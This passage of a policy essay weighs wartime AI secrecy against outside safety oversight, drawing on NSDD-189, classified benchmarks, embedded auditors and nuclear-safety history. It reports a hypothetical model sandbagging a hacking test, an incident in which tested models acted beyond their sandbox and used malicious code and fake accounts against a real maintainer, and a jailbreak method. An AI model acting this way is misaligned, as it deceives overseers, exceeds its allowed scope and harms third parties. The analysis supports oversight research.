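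The panel agreed that much American technology had reached the Soviet military, but found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. It also warned that controls could slow American progress, because science depends on access to earlier findings, often from seemingly unrelated fields, and on criticism from researchers around the world. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, meaning that the United States should stay safe by advancing faster than its rivals.

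The panel recommended no restrictions on university research unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

1. It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
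4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly countries that could also supply it control it equally well.

The panel recommended that officials consider classifying government-supported work that would demonstrably lead to military products within a short time. For the few remaining projects that met all four criteria, it proposed written agreements under which authors would send a manuscript to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to request changes. The university would keep the right to publish. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working on a project it funded, but would have to record each restriction.

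The criteria would treat safety and capabilities research differently. A paper on how to catch a model hiding its reasoning concerns a fast-moving technology, but it would probably give a rival little military advantage, and researchers in other countries could work on the same problem, so it should remain open. A much cheaper way to train frontier models might meet all four criteria if only one American company knew it. Many training methods would still fail the fourth criterion, because Chinese developers make and publish many advances of their own.

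However, the panel was writing about universities in peacetime, and its standard for a near-term military benefit would be easier to meet during a war. The panel also doubted that the voluntary review of cryptography papers would work in other fields.

President Reagan adopted much of the panel's approach on September 21, 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), set a policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must use classification, and it must decide whether to classify before it awards the grant. Officials may not restrict unclassified work unless a statute allows it.

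Under this rule, officials must either classify a project, with the paperwork and limits that involves, or leave the researchers alone. They cannot discourage publication through vague conditions in a contract. But the exception for statutes matters because export controls rest on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published soon afterward in *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole.

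The policy has survived for four decades. The Defense Department reaffirmed its commitment to NSDD-189 in 2025, according to COGR, an association of research universities. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced new steps against foreign influence and theft in research the department funds. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) also asks officials to protect sensitive research without violating Americans' rights or "unduly slowing the pace of innovation".

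NSDD-189 protects federally funded safety research at colleges, universities and laboratories, but it would do little for frontier AI companies because it explicitly excludes proprietary research. A president could also replace the directive in wartime without asking Congress. It is mainly useful as a model for a narrower law.

### Telling a rival about nuclear locks

The United States has also deliberately shared a safety idea with an enemy. On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive links for the American nuclear weapons spread among NATO commands, including those meant for allied forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). These locks, later called permissive action links, prevent anyone without the right code, such as a rogue officer or a thief, from arming a weapon.

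The order was secret, but American officials chose to make the idea public because they wanted the Soviet Union to protect its own weapons in a similar way. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. An unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so better Soviet locks would have made the United States safer too.

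Officials could disclose the idea because it revealed almost nothing about how to build a better bomb. They kept the codes and the detailed engineering secret. It is hard to know how much the disclosure influenced Soviet designers, who had their own reasons to prevent unauthorized use.

Some AI safety research could be shared for the same reason. The United States would benefit if an enemy knew how to detect a fault that might make its military AI attack without orders. But a lock is a separate part added to a weapon, whereas many safety methods change how developers train the model. The more a method changes training, the harder it is to share without helping the enemy build a more capable system.

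### Testing a safety exemption

Suppose Congress passed a wartime AI secrecy law with a safety research exemption based on the Corson panel's ideas. Authors would submit papers to expert reviewers, who would have 60 days to respond. Unlike the panel's reviewers, they could block publication, but only of details that met all four of the panel's criteria, with the wartime enemy in place of the Soviet Union.

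#### A jailbreak method

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to develop a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. They found strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests when added to them. The same strings often worked on closed models from other companies. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

If a team found a stronger jailbreak during a war, an enemy might use it to get help with hacking. But the enemy could probably find the method too, since anyone with an account can experiment on a commercial model. The fourth criterion would then not apply, and reviewers would have to let the team publish once its 60 days ended, whether or not developers had fixed their models.

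The exemption therefore needs a rule about timing. Software security researchers commonly report a flaw to the software's maker and publish after the maker has had time to fix it. The team could send the full method to every affected developer, publish a general warning at once and release the details later. This would delay academics somewhat but preserve most of the benefit of publication.

Developers cannot repair copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so delaying publication longer would not help much unless users replaced those copies. Intelligence officers might also want to keep the method secret for use in attacks on foreign systems, the same conflict of interest that the NSA has in cryptography. The reviewers should therefore not answer to an agency that would benefit from leaving the flaw in place.

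#### An interpretability result that improves training

Suppose researchers studying a model's internal activity find a signal that shows when the model is guessing rather than recalling a fact. A monitor based on the signal could warn doctors not to trust an answer. Developers could also use the signal during training to teach the model to check its work, which would make it better at research and weapons design.

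The reviewers could publish the monitor and withhold the training method, but a competent reader would quickly think of training a model on the signal. The paper's best evidence might also come from an experiment that trained a model this way, and without it, readers could not judge whether the signal was real.

Classifying papers according to their authors' purpose would not help. If papers labeled "safety" were exempt, capabilities researchers would have a strong incentive to use the label, and officials would soon stop trusting it. Classifying papers according to their effects would restrict much of the most useful safety research, because a model that reliably does what its developers intend is also a better product and a better weapon.

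The fourth criterion would give some protection, since foreign researchers also study the internals of open-weight models. But the reviewers would probably keep a result secret if it depended on a frontier model available only in America. They could still let safety researchers at other approved laboratories read it, which would allow replication and some criticism but exclude most university researchers and nearly all foreigners. The third premise is strongest here, because the same fact is valuable for both safety and capabilities, and no editing can separate the two uses.

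#### A model that deceived its testers

Suppose testers discover that a model deliberately failed a test of its hacking ability, then hacked successfully when it believed nobody was watching. Publishing this finding would warn every organization using the same model, or one trained in a similar way, that its own tests might be misleading, without showing an enemy how to build the model.

The report contains some sensitive facts about what the model can do, and if the military relies on the model, an enemy might look for situations in which it misbehaves. Publishing the exact test could also spoil it, because later models might learn to recognize it from their training data. The testers could withhold the questions and the hacking details but still publish what the model did, how often, and how they found out. They could give the complete test to trusted researchers elsewhere.

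Officials would find this report easier to edit than the interpretability paper. But they might be more reluctant to release it, because the developer could lose customers and the military could lose confidence in a system it wanted to use. The ban on using classification to hide mistakes would not help much, because officials could always cite the risk that an enemy would exploit the flaw. At Chernobyl, the people who knew about the dangerous rods were also responsible for the design. An exemption would work for this report only if someone other than the developer and its military customers could decide to release it.

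## Outside auditing under classification

An accountant can check a company's books without publishing them, and an auditor with a security clearance could in principle check a secret AI model. The third premise, that secrecy cuts safety work off from the openness it needs, could therefore apply to published papers but not to auditing. Whether auditing can work under secrecy depends on who gives the auditor access and whether anyone outside learns the findings. In 2026 the American government set up a secret system for testing frontier models, and within months two of the leading companies gave private auditors more access.

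### A classified benchmark

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It required the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" within 60 days to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

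The NSA's director decides this after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. Read literally, that provision has the director set the threshold but doesn't specify who applies it to each model. Hickok, who runs a policy center on AI and digital rights, assumed in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the director would also decide individual cases. The order provides for no outside review or appeal. Officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

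Taking part is voluntary. A developer may:

- ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore end when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order also states that this section does not authorize a mandatory license. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models.

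OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that officials had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this sequence as evidence that the program is voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but OpenAI's announcement confirms the government's request.

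An outside auditor would notice that the benchmark covers little, since a model that hacks poorly but deceives its users would pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, toward protecting AI and infrastructure from attack. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days proves too short to find the risks.

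### The unpublished framework

On August 4, officials briefed a handful of companies on the finished framework and told them the public would not see it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials also planned a public event to promote the framework.

Outsiders have learned about the framework's contents from people who were briefed on it or who spoke to those who were. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a source told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, not early versions. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who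 uses them and limits on access for the company's own employees. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable AI rules, said that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers objected on commercial grounds. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and companies that have not read the rules can hardly decide whether to volunteer. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than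 two dozen organizations had asked for the framework to be published. Democrats in Congress were still asking for its release in October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to publish it.

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why the benchmark is secret, so the arguments for secrecy come from others. Hickok, though a critic, accepts that it stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also tune its model to score just below it. Companies might not hand over unreleased models without a promise of confidentiality, which the order gives them.

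These are good reasons for hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but weaker ones for hiding the procedure. The Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formula it uses to pick tax returns for audit, yet it publishes the tax rules and the steps for an appeal. Officials could likewise publish who reviews a model, how long the review may take and what a company can do if it disagrees.

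### The civilian testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, had been the government's main AI tester. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not require the results to be made public.

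In June several outlets reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments. The reports rely on unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes. The closest thing to an official document is a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), but he was relying on press reports. Nobody has published an order, so the claim should carry little weight.

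The center's publications are better evidence. NIST, its parent agency, lists several since June, and the model assessments among them all concern Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, compares that model with two named American ones that were already several months old. Two weeks later, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The assessment does not name those American models, so an American hospital could learn from it how dangerous the Chinese model is, but not which American model came closest to finishing the attack.

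The center's habit of publishing about rivals but not about American companies began before the June order, though the order may have entrenched it. In 2024 the center's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint tests of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the assessments on NIST's list for 2025 and the spring of 2026 concern DeepSeek.

The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its task is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, according to NIST's page on the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would start answering to the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that the White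 House had removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April. A tester whose managers answer to the President's advisers will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the administration.

Still, the same agencies have encouraged some openness. In October the center, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) include "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". An intelligence agency has therefore advised companies to tell the public when they lose control of a model, at least in peacetime.

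### Auditors inside the laboratories

Private auditors gained more access in the same months. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access much like that of its own employees. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. The company may require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

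OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the last two of which build tools for looking inside models. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the auditors' authority. Examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. But an embedded auditor can watch a model while the company is still building it and using it internally, and the government's review reportedly begins only when a model is nearly ready to launch. It is not publicly known whether the reported limits on employee access during that review also apply to embedded auditors. If they do, the auditors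 could lose access to the model in the last month before release.

### What a marking would change for one auditor

Suppose an American auditor works for a nonprofit and has a desk at a frontier AI company. The company signs a defense contract for its newest model, and officials classify the work done under it.

Until now, an AI company and an outside auditor's employer have decided together whether she may enter. Under classification, a government official decides by granting or refusing a clearance and a need to know, and most of her foreign colleagues will get neither. If officials refuse or withdraw her clearance, a judge will probably not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an outside board could not review the merits of such a decision. An agency could therefore remove an auditor it disliked without defending its reason in court. Even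 if she has a clearance, compartmentalization could keep her from seeing the training data.

Before classification, the company redacted an outside auditor's report to protect its business secrets, but readers could see that the report existed. Under classification, the marking on the material she audits carries over to her report, and she must submit anything she writes on the subject for review before she publishes it. If she publishes classified findings anyway, she risks prison rather than a lawsuit or losing her place at the company.

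Classification also moves the power to overrule an outside auditor from the company to the government. An official with classification authority decides what the public can read, and the company cannot release the findings even if it wants to. The auditor may formally challenge the marking. The agency should answer within 60 days, and if it has not answered after 120, she can appeal to a panel, but executive branch officials sit on that panel too. A new model may have replaced the one she tested before the panel rules.

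#### The British incident

In a July 2026 audit, the UK AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and deliberately turned off some safeguards. The models went beyond the test environment and targeted real people and organizations. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorized actions, which it attributed to a few connected behaviors. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

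In October it published a longer study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model did not attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be partly an effect of the test. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

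Had the account been an American classified document, officials could have found a reason to withhold almost every part of it.

| What the institute made public | Reason officials could give for withholding it | Who would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two | An enemy would learn which model is harder to control | Customers choosing between models |
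| The models used fake identities and deceptive emails | Attackers could copy the methods | Maintainers of other software projects |
| Testers had switched safeguards off and left the internet on | An enemy would learn how the government tests | Other testers about to make the same mistake |
| Telling the model that its target was real did not reduce attacks | An enemy could exploit the weakness in a military system | Researchers trying to explain the behavior |

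The third row matters most for oversight because it records the institute's own mistake, and American officials could get around the ban on using classification to hide mistakes by truthfully calling the test conditions sensitive.

The incident also had witnesses. GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service, and the people who received the emails could have gone to the press. If a model misbehaved on the sealed network of a closed project, only cleared staff would know.

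American officials could have prevented a British report by denying testers access to the models, though they could not have classified it. While it lasted, the June directive kept British testers from using Anthropic's two models without a license. The unpublished framework may also restrict sharing with other governments. In wartime, the United States might share a model with Britain only if Britain agreed to keep the test results secret.

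### Who else could check

#### Congress and the courts

Members of Congress do not need clearances to receive classified information, but most of their staff do, and agencies usually brief the intelligence or armed services committees rather than the whole body. Executive Order 14409 does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress, and, as Hickok points out, it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for lawmakers. Congress can still demand answers by threatening to cut an agency's funding. A member can also disclose a secret during a legislative proceeding without being prosecuted, as Senator Mike Gravel did in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Few members would do this in wartime, and fewer could judge a technical dispute about an AI model without expert help.

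Courts rely on others to bring them evidence, and the government can sometimes withhold it by claiming secrecy. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia, and three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The government refused, claiming that the plane had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described a poorly maintained plane that lacked heat shields the Air Force had ordered, and it revealed little about the equipment. Judges may examine such documents in private, but they often defer to officials. An auditor's report on a military AI accident could be withheld in the same way.

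#### Whistleblowers and information requests

Intelligence employees and contractors can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld a complaint about the President's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible and urgent, and Congress received it only after a public dispute. The law does not protect someone who takes classified findings to a newspaper. An embedded auditor could therefore warn a few lawmakers but not the hospitals that use the model.

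Freedom-of-information requests would achieve less. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records and confidential business information, and the second exemption would cover much of what companies give the government. A separate 1959 law lets the NSA refuse to disclose its activities. Any one of these grounds would probably defeat a request for the benchmark results. The Act does not cover a private company's own files.

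#### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places more direct duties on frontier developers than any other American law. It applies in full to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks and report a serious danger to the authorities.

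SB 53 lets a company black out passages in what it publishes to protect national security or comply with federal law. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers at least learn that something is missing. But the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract, so a wartime contract could override the duty to publish.

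The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission, which can order its own evaluation. The Act exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A model sold to both armies and hospitals would still be covered for its civilian uses, so its developer might face a European demand for information that American law forbade it to share. A closed American project that sold nothing in Europe would have no obligations to the Commission.

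SB 53 and the AI Act would preserve the most outside scrutiny if the government guarded only the newest models and let commercial sales continue.

### Can oversight work inside secrecy?

Defenders of classification can reply that the United States has overseen dangerous secret technology for decades without publishing the details. Their best example is nuclear weapons safety, which has a mixed record.

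Bob Peurifoy was an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. *Command and Control* (2013), by the journalist Eric Schlosser, describes tests at Sandia showing that fire could defeat older safety devices. Circuit boards char and begin to conduct electricity, and melting solder can connect wires meant to stay apart. In a burning plane, stray current might then reach a weapon's detonators. Sandia's engineers put the critical parts behind switches that respond only to a unique signal, and added components that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon inoperable.

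At Peurifoy's urging, Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, sent the government a formal warning in November 1974 and urged officials to fit older weapons with the new devices or retire them. New designs began to include the devices in 1977, but the military was slow to spend money on old weapons that it considered safe enough. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for about three hours. A strong wind kept the flames away from the weapons.

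Peurifoy had a clearance, the evidence and a senior job, but he still spent about 16 years arguing. Outside pressure helped end the delay. In May 1990 *The Washington Post* reported on the danger of a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert, and within weeks Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missile removed from those planes.

That year the House Armed Services Committee also asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the whole arsenal. They had clearances and access to the weapons laboratories but did not answer to the officials responsible for the weapons. In an unclassified report published in December, they wrote that new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown that the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed for some warheads. They recommended modern safety devices throughout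 the arsenal and separate teams to look for flaws.

The Drell panel is the strongest evidence that oversight can work under classification. Congress chose the reviewers, they saw the secrets, and the public could read their conclusions, which did not reveal how to build a warhead. However, when the panel questioned the design of the Trident II missile, which packs its warheads close to the fuel of its third stage, the Navy kept the design. Retiring many old weapons after the Cold War also brought some of the safety improvement that the panel had wanted from the new devices.

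A wartime AI project could set up a similar panel, but it would have trouble finding members with clearances, and they would lack the decades of weapons testing that Drell, Foster and Townes could draw on.

In 1988 Congress created a permanent body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to oversee safety at the plants and laboratories where the Energy Department makes and maintains weapons. It has up to five members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its staff include inspectors who live near the main sites, and it publishes their regular reports. The Board cannot give orders, but the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject each of its recommendations. In 2018 the department issued rules that narrowed the Board's access to sites and staff, and Congress responded by strengthening its right of access.

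The Board's example shows that resident inspectors can work in a secret industry and still publish, which is close to what METR now does at Anthropic. But Congress excluded the safety of the weapons from the Board's work. An AI board with the same limits could inspect the data center and the security of the weights without assessing whether the model was safe.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security, is more doubtful about oversight of this kind. In *The Double Black Box* (2025) she argues that military and intelligence uses of AI are opaque in two ways. Even the people who build an AI system often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, and secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing how officials used it. An outsider who learned of a bad decision might not know whether to blame the model or its operators, and officials might not know either.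 Congress, courts and internal lawyers would then struggle to establish whether a decision was legal, competent and justified.

Deeks suggests that Congress treat the government's riskiest uses of AI somewhat like covert action, which the President must approve personally and report to the intelligence committees. She also looks to less formal checks, including the companies that supply the systems and allied governments that can refuse to cooperate. She writes mainly about how the government uses AI, at a time when private companies still do most of the research in the open market. A closed wartime project would make the research secret too, and the companies she counts on to check the government would be working for it.

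## Would capabilities work continue?

A wartime government would close off AI research to beat an enemy, so it would want capabilities research to continue in secret. The fourth premise is that the government could do this successfully, and that secrecy would harm capabilities research less than it would harm safety research.

### The bomb project and the people left outside it

The Manhattan Project is the obvious evidence that capabilities work could continue under secrecy. General Groves's compartmentalization kept many scientists from talking freely, yet the project tested a bomb in July 1945, a little over three years after Roosevelt approved the Army program. Other wartime teams secretly developed radar and the proximity fuse, which detonates a shell near its target.

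*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter on the harms of government secrecy, explains why secrecy did so little visible damage to the atomic bomb project. The project employed most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists in the United States, Britain and Canada, including recent refugees from Europe. The people best able to use a new result were already on the project, so few of those it excluded could have helped much.

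A 1946 report on wartime science, which the chapter quotes, was more critical of secrecy. According to the report, enemy scientists had often discovered American secrets for themselves, and secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage". Many scientists were then campaigning for openness, so the report may overstate the harm, and there is no way to check how the work would have gone without secrecy.

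An AI project could try to hire as thoroughly as Groves did. A government could put many of the top companies' 5,000 or so technical staff in one organization, but not the 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. Secrecy would therefore slow capabilities research to the extent that the research relies on that larger group.

### What companies already hide

The leading American AI companies publish few of their training methods. If a team at one of them found a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the company would probably keep the method secret so that its competitors couldn't use it. Classifying the method would therefore probably not reduce what the public learns about it.

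Suppose a safety team at the same company finds that a popular technique for monitoring models fails when a model reasons without writing its thoughts down. The company has much less reason to hide this than a capabilities result, and might publish it to warn others or to look responsible. Classification would block that paper, and because companies already have reason to keep capabilities results secret, it would reduce publication of safety research more than of capabilities research.

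This is a strong argument for the premise, but it is based only on papers. Commercial secrets also leak in ways that classified ones should not. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* describes research by the economist Eric von Hippel, who found that engineers at rival firms often help each other with technical problems, as long as doing so does not give away a crucial advantage and they can expect a favor in return. AI researchers also change employers and take what they have learned with them. California, where several of the leading companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. If one expert can explain a major training insight to another in ten minutes, as researchers told Harris and Harris, such contacts may spread more knowledge than papers do.

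Classification would cut off most of this exchange. In unclassified laboratories, new ideas often arrive through a well-connected colleague who follows outside work and passes on what matters. The chapter found no sign of such people in classified fields, where information mostly moves in written reports. Need-to-know rules would limit conversations even inside the project. Capabilities researchers would therefore lose more than a comparison of published papers suggests.

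Secrecy can also make bad decisions more likely. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy secretly chose a system for aiming its ships' guns. According to the chapter, secrecy was a major reason it chose the inferior system, and the navy suffered severely for that choice at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. A closed AI project could make a similar mistake when it chose a design for a training run that would use most of the country's AI chips. Rival companies now make such choices separately, so one company's mistake does not bind the others.

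Two features of a closed project would help capabilities research. Classification restricts what leaves the project, so cleared researchers could still read everything that outsiders published. In a merged project, researchers from competing companies could also see each other's best methods for the first time, unless managers compartmentalized the work too tightly.

Safety research would gain less than capabilities research from access to outside papers. A university researcher who wants to know whether a secret model deceives its testers must be able to examine that model, and the project's staff must then learn what she found.

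### When AI does the research

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. They don't need background checks, move to competitors or discuss their work at conferences. As they become able to design and run more experiments, a closed project needs fewer people with security clearances. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 show that models can already produce important results inside a company that publishes none of the details.

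The same systems could also do safety research, so automation need not favor capabilities. But capabilities researchers can often check results easily. If an AI system proposes a new training method, a laboratory can train two small models, with and without it, and compare their scores. It is much harder to check whether a model would behave well when nobody was watching. A model that helps with the checking may share the fault it is looking for, and models already recognize some tests. People would need to check more of the safety work, and independent reviewers would be especially useful.

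Automation therefore probably reduces dependence on outsiders sooner in capabilities research than in safety research. Someone must still choose which problems to work on and decide whether to believe surprising results, so losing many of its best people would hurt a project even if it had plenty of computing power.

### Who could get in

Many of those people are foreign-born, well over half by the estimate that Harris and Harris cited. MacroPolo, a think tank, examined papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among authors at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Neither source measures citizenship, and some of these researchers have become Americans, so the share who could not get a clearance is smaller than these figures suggest. The conference data are also four years old. Even so, a project that admitted only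 citizens would probably lose a large part of its potential staff, and during a war with China it would probably distrust some citizens too.

Americans would have to wait for security clearances. A contractor's employee now waits 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. The investigation takes 97 of those days, and officials then take 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff have two months to get clearances, about a quarter of the present average for Top Secret.

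Official figures look better because they cover only the investigation and only the fastest 90% of cases. By that measure, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the time for the most demanding investigations, including those for Top Secret clearances, fell from 157 days to 60. Pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Past data have also been unreliable. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, cites a 2023 review by the intelligence community's inspector general that found several of seven organizations did not accurately record or report their processing times.

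AI may shorten the wait for security clearances. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the clearance agency's claim in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, though an official also described the work as something the agency was "trying" to do. In the available data, which cover only about half of agencies, about 80% of new workers already start after a preliminary check while the full investigation continues. A wartime government could clear a few thousand AI researchers quickly by accepting more risk, as Vannevar Bush did when he overrode the Navy's objection to Arthur Compton.

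Clearance rules would still favor capabilities researchers. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own, so an agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor them. A defense contractor has a strong reason to sponsor an engineer who trains its models. A professor who wants to test the contractor's safety claims also needs a sponsor, but the obvious ones are the contractor and its military customer, which may have less reason to sponsor someone checking those claims.

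### Wartime patents

The United States has imposed secrecy on private inventors on a large scale before. From July 1940 until the end of World War II, the patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, on roughly one application in 25. The orders covered inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, and inventors could not appeal them. The government lifted nearly all of them on one day, November 30, 1945.

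That sudden end allowed the economist Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, to measure the effects. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret. For each company that had received an order, he calculated the share of its wartime applications in each technology that became secret. He then compared how likely the company was to patent in that technology before and after the war.

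Heavy secrecy drove companies away from the affected technologies. Gross estimates that, after adjusting for prewar records, a company whose patent applications in a technology had all been made secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in it between 1946 and 1950 than a company with almost none made secret. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. The effect varied greatly by type of company.

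| Companies | Change in the chance of patenting in the technology, 1946–50 |
|---|---|
| All | −27 points |
| Without a wartime research contract from the OSRD | −40 points |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 points |
| With an OSRD contract | No significant change |

These companies may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross doubts this because he would expect large companies to switch more readily, but small companies reacted most.

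Gross also tested whether secrecy held back later inventors. Because the secrecy orders ended together, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for about five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared how often later patents cited these inventions with how often they cited unrestricted patents of the same type and year. Among inventors without OSRD contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. The difference showed up in patents filed three or four years afterward and then faded. Gross concluded that the country had lost a generation of follow-on inventions to long secrecy, though people did not forget the original ideas.

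Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross took new chemical terms from wartime patent titles and searched for them in the catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

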